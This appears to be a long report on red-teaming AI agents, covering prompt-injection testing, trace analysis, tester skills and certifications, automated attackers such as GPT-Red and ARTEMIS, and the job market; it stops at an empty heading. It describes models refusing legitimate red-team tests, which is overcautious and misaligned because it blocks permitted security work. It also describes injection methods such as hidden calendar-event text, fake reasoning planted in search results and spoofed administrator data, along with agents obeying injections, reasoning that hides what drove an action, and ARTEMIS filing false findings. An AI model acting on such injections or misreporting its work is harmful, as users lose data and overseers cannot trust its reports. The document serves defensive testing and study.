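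A chain of thought is just more model output, and it can omit whatever influenced the action. At step 3, the office agent might write, "I need the full record to confirm the charge", without mentioning the stranger's e-mail. An analyst who accepted this explanation would conclude that the agent was too thorough and might never find the hidden paragraph. The reasoning can also conflict with the action that follows. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 identified a prompt injection and then made the forbidden call. Written reasoning is a good source of ideas about a cause, but the analyst still needs the replay.

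### Private data and requests that nobody links

The trace of Anna Berg's case contains her address and phone number, so anyone who can read it has the same data as the attacker. TruLens filters private information out of traces from programming agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* and its companion pages let developers choose whether to record content. If the company records no content, the analyst can see that the browser submitted a form but not what it contained.

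One compromise is to give each private value its own random label and use that label wherever the value occurs. The analyst could then follow "phone-17" from the database to the web form without learning the number. This process will miss some names in free text, so the company should still limit who can read the traces and how long it keeps them. In a replica with invented customers, the tester can record everything because the customer data isn't real.

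Assembling a trace from several MCP servers has also become harder. Since the July 2026 revision, requests no longer carry a session identifier, so the ticket server's log doesn't show which calls came from the same run. The host has to create an identifier for each run and send it with every request. OpenTelemetry has conventions for MCP, which TrueFoundry says cover both ends of the connection and how to pass such identifiers between them. These conventions help only if the server records the identifier and its operator shares the log.

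Without an identifier, the analyst has to match requests by their times and contents, which becomes unreliable when several employees use the agent at once. The tester can check for this in advance by having two employees ask about different customers at the same time, then trying to separate the two runs using only the logs.

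## Which skills does the work need, and how are they taught?

Few testers will be good at everything a test of the office agent requires. Someone has to know what MCP permits, build a copy of the mailbox, write an e-mail that misleads a model, read the trace and work out how often the attack succeeds. The table breaks the work into nine tasks, each with a suggested work sample that would show an employer whether a candidate can do it.

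| Task | Skill | Evidence of competence | Closest existing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Deciding what the agent must never do and who could cause it | A list of forbidden outcomes for an unfamiliar agent, each with a realistic attacker | Penetration testing |
| Protocol and authorisation testing | Sending invalid messages and misused tokens under the right protocol version | Finding a planted flaw, such as a ticket draft that another employee can open | Penetration testing |
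| Building a fuzz harness | Getting a server to run with real accounts and data, and writing a rule for failure | A harness that finds a known flaw and lists the tools it never managed to run | Software testing |
| Designing injection tests | Writing text that fits the agent's task, and changing it after each failure | New attacks that work on tasks the candidate didn't practise on | Social engineering, in part |
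| Building and containing the environment | Copying services, resetting them and blocking outside connections | A replica in which normal tasks work and no outside address answers | System administration |
| Trace analysis | Following data and instructions back to their source | A correct explanation of a leak whose cause the examiner knows, confirmed by replays | Incident response and machine learning, in part |
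| Statistics | Keeping attacks, attempts and goals apart, and stating the uncertainty | Success rates that a colleague can recalculate from the raw runs | Machine learning |
| Knowledge of the business | Knowing which payments and records are normal | Verdicts on borderline cases that the system's owner agrees with | The company's own staff |
| Reporting and disclosure | Explaining damage, cause and reliability to the people who can fix the flaw | A report from which a developer can reproduce the problem | Penetration testing |

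### What carries over from other fields

Penetration testers already have many of the skills this work needs. They agree on the scope of a test in advance, abuse logins and permissions, keep evidence, and report a flaw privately before it becomes public. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, compares testing an agent to an end-to-end security assessment rather than to writing clever prompts.

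The biggest adjustment for penetration testers is that attacks on a model don't work every time. In advice based on the experience of Google's AI red team, Google Cloud compares attacking AI to social engineering (manipulating people) and contrasts it with exploits that behave the same way on every run.

Professional model evaluators expect such variation. They repeat runs, hold back some tasks for the final test and check automated judges against human ones. But many of them have probably never misused a login token or had to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw before telling the public.

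Some of the work is too new for anyone to have much experience of it. Outside testers have had less than two years with MCP, and only about ten weeks with the July 2026 revision. Trace analysis combines the skills of incident responders, who follow stolen data through server logs, and machine learning engineers, who debug agents that give wrong answers. Few people in either group are likely to have traced a leak to a hidden paragraph and confirmed the cause by replaying the run. They also have little to practise on, since collections such as *Who&When* contain no attacks.

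### Block's attack on its own agent

The payments company Block developed Goose, an open-source agent that writes code and automates office work through MCP servers. In an exercise called Operation Pale Fire, Block's security staff tried to use Goose to break into employees' laptops. *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, Block's account of the exercise, is unusually open about the failed attempts, so it shows where each skill mattered.

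The team began with threat modelling. It surveyed the MCP extensions that employees commonly used and looked for any that brought outsiders' text into the model's context. A calendar extension did, because a stranger could put an event on an employee's work calendar without sending an e-mail about it. The team then wrote an injection for the event's description that would make Goose download and run a program, and hid it from human readers. Colleagues in threat intelligence, who study what real attackers do, helped make that program behave like common data-stealing malware, so the exercise could also test whether Block's defenders would notice a realistic theft.

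The first campaign produced nothing in about five days. The team could send only about 50 invitations a day before it reached Google's limit, which hadn't shown up in rehearsal because invitations within one organisation are exempt. Missing that limit was a failure of environment building. Block gives other reasons for the poor result. Employees could choose from many models, so wording tuned for one might not work on another. Their calendars and tools differed, and the same model could behave differently from one run to the next. An update to the calendar extension during the campaign also made it fetch the wrong dates, so it often missed the planted event.

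After roughly 250 invitations without a success, a statistician would ask how many employees had asked Goose about their calendar that week. Block's account doesn't give that number. The team watched for requests to its own web server, which would reveal a successful attack. If no request came, the team couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the attack or never received it. Traces from the employees' sessions would have shown which had happened, although collecting them might have alerted the defenders.

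In the second campaign the team used recipes, which are packages of instructions and settings that Goose users share. It invited employees to a meeting, presented slides as if it were an internal training session, and walked them through running a poisoned recipe. Several employees ran it, and the requests reached the team's server, but a typo in the injected text kept the final program from running. One full rehearsal of the finished attack would probably have caught the error.

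The third attempt succeeded. The team contacted Goose's developers through public channels and claimed to have found a bug in how recipes handled Arabic, which runs from right to left. One team member knew right-to-left text well enough to make the bug look genuine, and this knowledge, which has nothing to do with AI security, was the decisive skill. An employee opened the recipe to investigate, and the program ran on that person's laptop.

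Block's detection staff soon noticed unusual behaviour, isolated the laptop and worked with the attackers to reconstruct the sequence from the agent's prompt to the activity on the machine. The work combined trace analysis with ordinary incident response. The reporting led to several repairs. Events from unknown senders no longer appear on employees' main calendars unless the employee responds to them. Goose now strips out invisible characters and shows a recipe's instructions when someone loads it.

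The account credits eight contributors, and the exercise also drew on the threat-intelligence and detection teams. An employer who looks for one person with all nine skills is probably making a mistake. The exercise is weaker evidence about Goose itself, because the successful attack needed an employee who was trying to help with a bug report. It doesn't show how often a planted calendar event would work on its own.

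### What experienced teams advise

Microsoft's AI Red Team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the damage an attack could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The team records each finding under five headings: the system, the person the tester plays, the methods, the weakness and the impact. That person can be an attacker or an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident. For the office agent, a tester would start with "another customer's data reaches Anna Berg" and then choose whether to attack through an e-mail, a poisoned tool or a web page.

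They also advise testers to try simple attacks first. Hand-written prompts often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, gradient-based methods, which use a model's internal mathematics to calculate an effective input. These methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. One of Microsoft's operations combined several hand-written injections to steal private user data, and its success depended on understanding how the product's parts fitted together.

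Testers need conventional security knowledge because some flaws are in the software around the model. In a video-processing application, the team found that an outdated version of the media program FFmpeg allowed server-side request forgery through a specially made video file.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also conclude that automation needs human judgement. Language models can recognise hate speech in a reply, but the team found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, so it brought in experts. In a test of the office agent, the expert might be an accountant who can tell an unusual refund from a fraudulent one. Repeating prompts is also important. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

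The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) deals specifically with agents, including failures such as permission escalation, memory manipulation and flaws in how a system coordinates its agents. It is meant for developers and security architects as well as testers. The *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)* page on *Agentic AI*, a documentation site, summarises the guide as twelve categories of threat and four phases of work: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. A team new to agents could use the categories as a checklist, then apply Microsoft's method to decide which matter for its product.

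The Cloud Security Alliance calls traditional red-teaming methods insufficient for agents. That is fair if it means the methods miss some problems, but Microsoft's FFmpeg case shows that a team that drops them will miss others. Microsoft's advice is limited because it comes from one team's experience, with no comparison group that worked differently, and its count of products ends a month before MCP appeared.

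### Who does this work?

Two interview studies describe people who red-team AI, though most of them test models for harmful text. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, and the most experienced had four years.

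Interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that a skilled tester can still fail if the employer sets the wrong limits. One interviewee at a social media company checked only the keywords on an assigned list, and the team's discussions didn't go beyond it. Another, a contractor, described managers who furiously ordered a halt to the attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. When the researchers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. Threat modelling starts with that question, so lacking a clear answer is a more basic gap than not knowing the latest attack.

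In several of the organisations, the same people attacked a system and proposed the repairs. At Microsoft, the red team finds the risks and product teams develop the fixes. Combining the two jobs saves time in a small company, but it also gives testers a reason to go easy on their own repairs, so someone else should retest them.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews in eight countries. Every participant had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Fourteen described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, while seven focused on safety or security. This is partly because the researchers began recruiting from 107 published datasets and code repositories, only 19 of which came purely from industry. Just three participants worked in industry. Such a sample would rarely include testers who write confidential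 reports for clients.

Neither study can therefore show what a typical tester of agents knows. Ren and colleagues turned away two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because the study concerned harm to users from generated content. Those two may have had more in common with someone testing the office agent than the participants did, since the damage there is a wrong payment rather than an offensive sentence.

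### What the courses teach and examine

Several large training providers have recently started selling certificates in AI security. OffSec (2026), known for practical hacking exams, teaches a course called AI-300. Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer* is a series of twelve online modules developed with Google. SANS Institute's *SEC536* covers penetration testing of AI systems, and CompTIA's *SecAI+* is a broader certificate for people who already work in IT security.

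| Training | Agents and MCP | Fuzzing and trace analysis | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSec, AI-300 | Separate modules on agents, multi-agent systems and MCP | Neither named in the syllabus | 24-hour practical, then a written report |
| Hack The Box, AI Red Teamer | MCP shares one module with other system flaws | Neither named in the module descriptions | 7-day practical with a written report |
| SANS Institute, SEC536 | One of three sections, shared with alignment and interfaces | Neither named in the section titles | Separate GAIPT exam; the course has 15 labs |
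| CompTIA, SecAI+ | Neither named in the summary of objectives | Neither named in the summary of objectives | 60 minutes, at most 60 questions |

OffSec's course comes closest to the work on the office agent. It also has modules on threat modelling and on attacks that exploit one agent's trust in another. According to OffSec's *AI-300* page, the course has 50 to 100 hours of material, costs at least $1,749 and is meant for experienced security professionals.

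OffSec's exam gives candidates a network of ten machines, two of which have no deliberate flaws. The five machines with AI weaknesses carry 75 of the 100 points, and the pass mark is also 75. A candidate who scores nothing on two of those five can reach at most 70, so conventional hacking alone won't earn the certificate. But OffSec doesn't announce which AI weaknesses the exam contains, so an employer can't tell from a pass whether the holder has ever attacked an MCP server. Candidates may use any tool, and OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI throughout. This resembles the real job, but it means the result measures the candidate and the AI together.

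OffSec marks the report strictly. A competent reader must be able to repeat the attack by copying each step, and OffSec deducts points for missing evidence. This is good training for reporting conventional flaws, but a report on an injection would also have to give the success rate and the model version.

Hack The Box devotes 63 of its 230 sections to altering a model's input so that it misclassifies something, for example by changing a few pixels in an image. The module that includes MCP has 14. This balance suits testers of spam filters or image recognition, but it fits poorly with Microsoft's finding that simple attacks on the whole system often work best. Two introductory modules, with 49 sections, do teach how models learn and how to evaluate them, knowledge that many penetration testers lack.

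Hack The Box launched a certificate based on these modules in April 2026, and it covers the same wide range. According to the company's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*, candidates must assess a complex AI system and write a commercial-quality report. They have seven days, which is enough time to run repeated trials if they think to do so.

The SANS Institute's learning goals include specific agent skills, such as abusing a tool's parameters, injecting text into an agent's context and shadowing tools on an MCP server. It advertises SEC536 as going beyond the "top 10" of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of common risks many security teams start from. Buyers should read the course descriptions closely, because similar names cover different work. SEC535, called Offensive AI, teaches people to attack ordinary systems using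 AI. SEC545 is for defenders and includes threat modelling and 20 labs.

Securing AI systems makes up 40% of CompTIA's exam. The rest covers basic concepts, the use of AI in defence, and governance. Some questions require candidates to perform a task, but with 60 questions they have an average of one minute for each, which is too little to build a fuzz harness or read a long trace. The certificate may still suit an administrator who has to configure the office agent safely and decide when to call in a tester.

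Some colleges prepare students for such certificates. The Community College of Baltimore County's evening class, *AI Cybersecurity Analyst (SecAI+ Certification)*, runs from late October to mid-December 2026 and costs $995. Students need earlier training in computer support, networks and security. Shorter specialist courses focus more on agents. The hacker conference DEF CON has scheduled a two-day course in Bahrain in November, *Attacking & Defending AI Systems, MCP, RAG, AI Agents through AIGoat*, which covers MCP and agents.

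Many people in security are mainly self-taught. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) includes a survey of 29 practitioners, of whom 93% had learned through self-study and 55% through formal education. The survey was small, tied to a hacking competition and not about AI testing, so its figures are only a rough guide. Learners can still get useful practice without a course. Public contests, such as those Gray Swan ran with CAISI, let people attack working agents, and successful attacks are evidence of skill at injection. But the organisers supply the agent, the goal and the judge, so participants practise few of the other tasks. To learn those, someone could install AgentDojo, write an attack and use replays to explain each success.

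The NICE framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers employers a common vocabulary for these skills. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Hack The Box's AI Range, a set of practice targets for companies, measures people and AI systems against NICE and other frameworks. This helps employers compare an exercise with a job description, but it doesn't show whether the exercise is difficult or realistic.

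### Do certified testers find more flaws?

Nobody appears to have published a study linking any of these certificates to better testing of agents. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) calls the certificate proof of a person's skills, but supports this only by describing the exam. A week of practical work is probably better evidence than an hour of questions, because it includes some of what the tester will do on the job.

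Even the practical exams don't test whether candidates can build an environment and keep it isolated, because the provider does both. Anthropic's models reached three real organisations because nobody had checked the isolation properly, and a tester could hold every certificate in the table without having practised that check.

A fair study would give certified and uncertified testers the same replica of an agent with planted flaws, then compare what they found and how many of their reports were false. It would have to match the groups for experience, because people who sit a hard exam are often already skilled. If 40% of uncertified testers and 60% of certified ones would find a given flaw, the study would need about 100 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

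Companies that select testers already hold data that could help show whether written applications predict how well testers perform. For the work described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked applicants about their experience of breaking AI systems and had a model, Claude 3 Opus, score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics on a five-point scale. It admitted the highest scorers and invited 405 people in all. Comparing these scores with the attacks each person later found would be an easy first test. Admitting some low scorers too would improve the test, because a company can't learn what rejected applicants would have found.

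## How much of the work can automated red-teaming do?

Software can already write and run most of the attacks in a test. It scores the results reliably when a program can check for the damage, and less reliably when a model has to judge a piece of text. People still do most of the work of choosing what to test, noticing unfamiliar kinds of flaw and deciding how much a flaw matters. In a test of the office agent, the work would divide roughly like this:

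| Stage | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | List servers and tools, and suggest attacks for each | Decide what the agent must never do and which systems testers may touch |
| Generating attacks | Write attacks and improve them after each failure | Decide what a realistic attacker could reach |
| Running attacks | Run hundreds and record every step | Isolate the replica and stop runs that go wrong |
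| Scoring | Look for a canary token or a payment, or have a model judge the text | Check borderline cases and a sample of the rest |
| Finding new classes of flaw | Discover new kinds of wording for a known point of attack | Notice points of attack that nobody has listed |
| Judging consequences | Calculate a severity rating | Decide what the flaw would cost the company |
| Reporting | Collect the evidence and draft the report | Decide whom to tell, and when |

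### One operator, 674 attacks

The security company Dreadnode sells a platform with an agent that automates much of this work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), written by Dreadnode employees, describes how it works. An operator types a goal in plain English. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of rewriting a prompt and 130 scoring rules, then writes a script, runs it and files the findings.

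In a case study by Dheekonda and colleagues, one operator used a red-teaming agent to test Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized model that Meta released in April 2025. The 68 goals included getting the model to write ransomware and a discriminatory job advertisement. The agent combined three attack methods with four ways of rewriting the prompt, such as translation or role play, and also tried prompts with no rewriting. It completed 674 attacks in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%, and the operator wrote no code.

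They conclude that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time anyone doing the same job by hand. The three hours also cover only a small part of what the platform can test. They say a full assessment takes days.

The test also didn't connect Llama Scout to a mailbox or database it could misuse. The model only received prompts and returned text. Dreadnode's catalogue includes tool poisoning and rug pulls, but the case study didn't use them. Chen and colleagues' attack program is better evidence for the office agent because they ran it against agents with working tools. Its success rate on customer-record tasks approached 100% after ten rounds of revision, and no single technique accounted for most of the successes.

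An automated tester can also refuse to run a test. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that the model running Dreadnode's agent sometimes mistakes legitimate tests for harmful requests. The team therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to write the attacks. Refusals also spoiled the VIPER-MCP runs that used Claude Haiku 4.5. A more compliant model solves this problem but may be worse at attacking.

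### Who checks the score?

The 85% success rate is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. But the paper's results table classes only 401 attacks as full successes and 20 as partial, and counts the other 253 as refusals. The two sets of figures would match if the 152 findings rated "low" in severity were attacks that the model refused. Without those findings, the success rate is 62%.

Kimi K2 also judged the attacks it had written. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judges can exaggerate or misclassify a result, and their platform lets an operator correct the verdicts. They don't report how many of the 573 findings a person checked.

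Tests of connected agents can often avoid this problem because a program can check whether a payment went out, but someone still has to find out why an attack failed. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested agents in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces and at first recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5. The traces showed that the agent often put off financial actions because details were missing, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Without reading the traces, they could have concluded that the agent was resisting attacks when it was waiting for an answer.

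### Do automated attackers beat people?

Dreadnode's earlier study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, the company's practice platform. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of the work, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved any automation, and in more than half of those the user also worked by hand.

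This comparison favours automation in two ways. Users chose whether to write a script, and those who did were probably more skilled or more determined. The researchers also inferred from the logs who had used automation, and their first rule labelled any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who gave up after three messages lowered the manual success rate.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Users who succeeded manually took a median of 1.5 minutes, while those who succeeded with automation took 11.6 minutes, partly because people tend not to write scripts for easy challenges. The data mainly support using automation for hard problems, where it can keep trying after a person would have stopped.

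One Crucible challenge resembles the office agent because its chatbot could query a database that contained a forbidden table. Of the 26 users who tried it, about 22 used automation, and half of those succeeded. None of the other four succeeded, but four is too few for a comparison. One script succeeded on its 614th attempt, when the model replied that the request was forbidden and then printed the table's contents.

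OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red was built to attack connected agents. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it against several defending models at once:

1. A program gives GPT-Red a malicious goal and one place to write, such as an e-mail or a search result that the defending agent will read.
2. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it reacts and revises them.
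3. The program inserts the final attack and rejects it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers had succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human result with a single attack and did much better when it could practise on the target first.

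The two sides didn't compete under equal conditions. The human attacks came from the earlier competition, whereas GPT-Red had trained against several of OpenAI's previous models. That training used roughly as much computing power as the same stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model, an amount few testers could afford. Still, the gap is large, and the attacks were indirect injections into agents with tools, so the result applies more directly to the office agent than Dreadnode's studies do.

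OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks in the competition's dataset. But GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, and the human attacks were written before GPT-5.6, so neither result shows how the model would perform against new attacks from outside OpenAI.

Zhang and colleagues used both people and programs to find attacks. They paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of work by seven expert red-teamers, who submitted 2,894 attacks. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model, so each successful attack cost about $52. Two automated attackers searched for more, and the researchers replayed all the attacks on six models in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Without the defence that the study was testing, at least one attack worked for 19.0% of the combinations of task and malicious goal on GPT-5.5,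 and for 14.3% on Claude Opus 4.7.

Seven fixed attacks had succeeded on only 0.8% and 0% of a broader set of combinations for the same two models. The automated attackers did not target either model directly, so the successes came from the experts or from attacks the automated attackers had developed against other models. The pooled results don't show whether the experts or the automated attackers did better, but a company that ran only the fixed attacks would have thought GPT-5.5 was almost immune.

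### AI agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues hired ten professionals to test a university network of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to several existing AI agents and to their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models. They scored each flaw on its severity and on how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. They compared up to ten hours of work by each participant.

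| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | About $60 |

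The figure for professionals is based on average US pay, not on the flat $2,000 that each participant received. The paper's summary cites the $18 version soon after the second-place result, but that version came seventh. The version that came second cost about as much as a professional. Both prices cover only the use of the models, although a researcher also watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

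Two of the professionals' 71 reports were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS, even though ARTEMIS has a component that checks findings before submission. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS reported smaller problems with the same page and moved on. Its reliance on text commands did help it break into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not open the page. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it could carry out the attacks but had trouble noticing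 where to look.

These results apply to the conventional part of testing an agent, such as finding an MCP server with no login or a search field that accepts database commands. They provide little evidence about prompt injection, since the targets were ordinary computers. The sample was also too small for statistical tests, and the IT staff let through suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked.

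ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and newer models are more capable. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that a model not specially trained in cybersecurity completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Amazon began selling an automated penetration-testing service in March 2026. Neither development shows whether newer systems submit fewer false reports.

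### Can software find new kinds of flaw?

GPT-Red provides some evidence that automated red-teaming can find new kinds of attack. During training, it learned to write text that looks like the defending model's own reasoning. In one example, a search result contained fake reasoning about a fictitious policy, followed by a command that would leak data. The defender treated the reasoning as its own and ran the command. Wallace and colleagues say that nobody had published this method when GPT-Red found it, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time.

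However, people had already decided where the attack would go and what it should achieve. The same was true when GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Staff gave it a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red achieved all three, and its attack on the real machine's agent included false data identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

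Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than automated tools where there are few earlier attacks to learn from. This is the case for many features of MCP's July 2026 revision. For example, someone first has to realise that a server might trust altered `requestState` data, and then a program can generate thousands of alterations.

An automated attacker rewarded only for success may also keep using one method that works. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so its developers added more defenders. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that most automated methods aim for a high success rate, and that leading AI developers judge the variety of attacks by inspection or use unpublished lists of strategies. A buyer therefore can't compare how much of the attack surface two products cover. Fuzzers have a similar limit, since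 a clean result covers only the flaws the fuzzer checks for.

### More findings than experts can check?

Dheekonda and colleagues argue that automation frees experts to decide what to test and which risks are acceptable, but Help Net Security warns that a team could mistake a dashboard with 232 "critical" findings for security while nobody decides which ones are real. Neither source measured how long it takes to review the findings.

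Review time depends heavily on whether someone checks every finding or only one per goal. If each finding takes ten minutes to review, one person would need about 96 hours to get through the 573 findings from three hours of testing. But those findings concern only 68 goals, so checking one example per goal would take about 11 hours, plus some time to replace examples that turn out to be false. ToFu's reports shrank by half in a similar way.

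How much people have to review also depends on the kind of test. ARTEMIS produced only 22 reports, which a person could check in a few days even if a third were wrong. For the office agent, a program can confirm that Peter Holm's phone number reached Anna Berg, so nobody has to judge whether it leaked. People have the most to review when a model judges text. Adding a second model to check the first only partly helps, because the second can also make mistakes, as METR found when its model read traces.

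Someone who knows the company still has to decide which findings to fix first. Dreadnode's platform calculates severity ratings from the type of goal and the judge's score, so it could give a leaked password for a closed account the same rating as one for the payroll system.

That person also has to decide what to disclose. Dreadnode's paper printed harmful outputs from Llama Scout, including working attack code, and Dheekonda confirmed he had not coordinated with Meta before publication. The agent had collected the evidence and labelled it for four security frameworks, but it was still up to a person to contact Meta.

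On this evidence, automation frees experts' time when software can verify the damage and group repeated findings. Otherwise, it mostly moves their work from writing attacks to reviewing findings, and if unreviewed findings are piling up, running more attacks only adds to the backlog. A company can check whether automation is freeing its testers' time by recording, for one month, how many minutes they spend on each finding and how many findings lead to a repair.

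## Are there enough trained people to meet demand?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who red-team AI agents, or of the jobs open to them. A shortage would mean that employers can't find enough of these testers at the pay they offer. To show one, a researcher would need to know how many competent testers exist, how many tests companies will pay for and how long jobs stay vacant. The published figures cover all of cybersecurity or all "AI skills", so they are only indirect evidence about agent testing.

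Demand can also be lower than need. The company with the office agent may badly need a test, but if nobody there worries about prompt injection, it won't advertise for a tester or hire an outside firm.

### What job advertisements show

Employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). It is the latest report from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the job site Indeed.

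Indeed found these postings through a keyword search. Recurring skills include Python programming, prompt writing and keeping models running in production. A posting for an analyst who supervises an AI system that sorts security alerts could therefore count, even if the analyst would never attack an agent.

In the same report, 27% of cybersecurity postings tagged as agent-related asked for AI red-teaming, compared with 55% for Python and 46% for prompt and context engineering. Even if every posting that asked for AI skills (28.5% of all cybersecurity postings) had this tag, only about 8% of all cybersecurity postings would ask for red-teaming. The true share is probably much lower, and some of those jobs may involve testing chatbots for harmful text.

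Network World attributes a much higher figure to the AI Workforce Consortium, reporting that 78% of cybersecurity jobs now require AI skills. This seems to be a misreading of the consortium's *ICT in Motion* (2025), which examined 50 job roles, most of them outside cybersecurity and ten in support fields such as finance, marketing and law. The report counted a role if more than 10% of its postings mentioned AI skills, and 39 of the 50 roles (78%) met that threshold. The 78% is therefore a share of roles and can't be compared directly with the 28.5%, which is a share of cybersecurity postings.

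US data don't show the same doubling. The staffing company CyberSN counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings from January to September 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports that the share mentioning AI or machine learning barely changed, from 15.1% to 14.6%. These figures imply that postings mentioning AI or machine learning fell from about 48,400 to 34,400.

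The consortium, by contrast, found that total cybersecurity postings in the G7 grew by 9.5%. The two counts cover different countries and overlap only from January to March 2026. They also use different data sources and probably different keywords. CyberSN's decline looks steeper because 2025 was an unusually strong year, and its 2026 total is only about 4% below 2024's. This conflict is a good reason not to treat the consortium's doubling as a measure of demand in any one country.

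Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage* (2026) reports CyberSN figures showing that postings for AI security engineers more than tripled to about 2,400, while postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half. AI security engineers still made up only about 1% of all the postings CyberSN counted. CyberSN classes them under defence, so many of them may build protections and rarely attack systems.

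CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) warns that it counts "postings, not people". A posting may lead to no hire, or to several. Postings also miss much of the market for outside testers, because a company that orders a test from a specialist firm doesn't advertise a job. One tester at such a firm might serve a dozen customers in a year.

### Pay, vacancies and completed courses

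If testers are scarce, employers should be paying more for them. The consortium reports that the median advertised salary in US cybersecurity postings that require AI skills is 14.9% above the median for all US cybersecurity postings. The comparison doesn't control for seniority, so the premium may partly reflect more experienced staff. It also covers all AI skills, including building AI systems, so it is weak evidence that testers are scarce.

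Zhang and colleagues paid seven experts roughly $139 an hour to attack agents, more than twice the rate Lin and colleagues give for US penetration testers. But short contracts usually pay more per hour than salaried jobs, and seven people are too few to establish a market rate.

There appear to be no public figures on how long employers take to fill agent-testing posts or how many people have passed the new AI red-teaming exams. The consortium's members aim to train 130 million people in AI skills generally, but that target doesn't measure how many people have learned to test agents.

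In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders to choose up to three abilities that were hardest to find in entry-level candidates. The most common choice was experience of working with AI agents, at 49%, but 48% chose technical knowledge of cybersecurity and 45% chose human skills such as communication. Employers therefore seem to find agent experience about as scarce as the basics. The question was about beginners, whereas courses such as OffSec's are for experienced security staff.

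### What the workforce surveys measured

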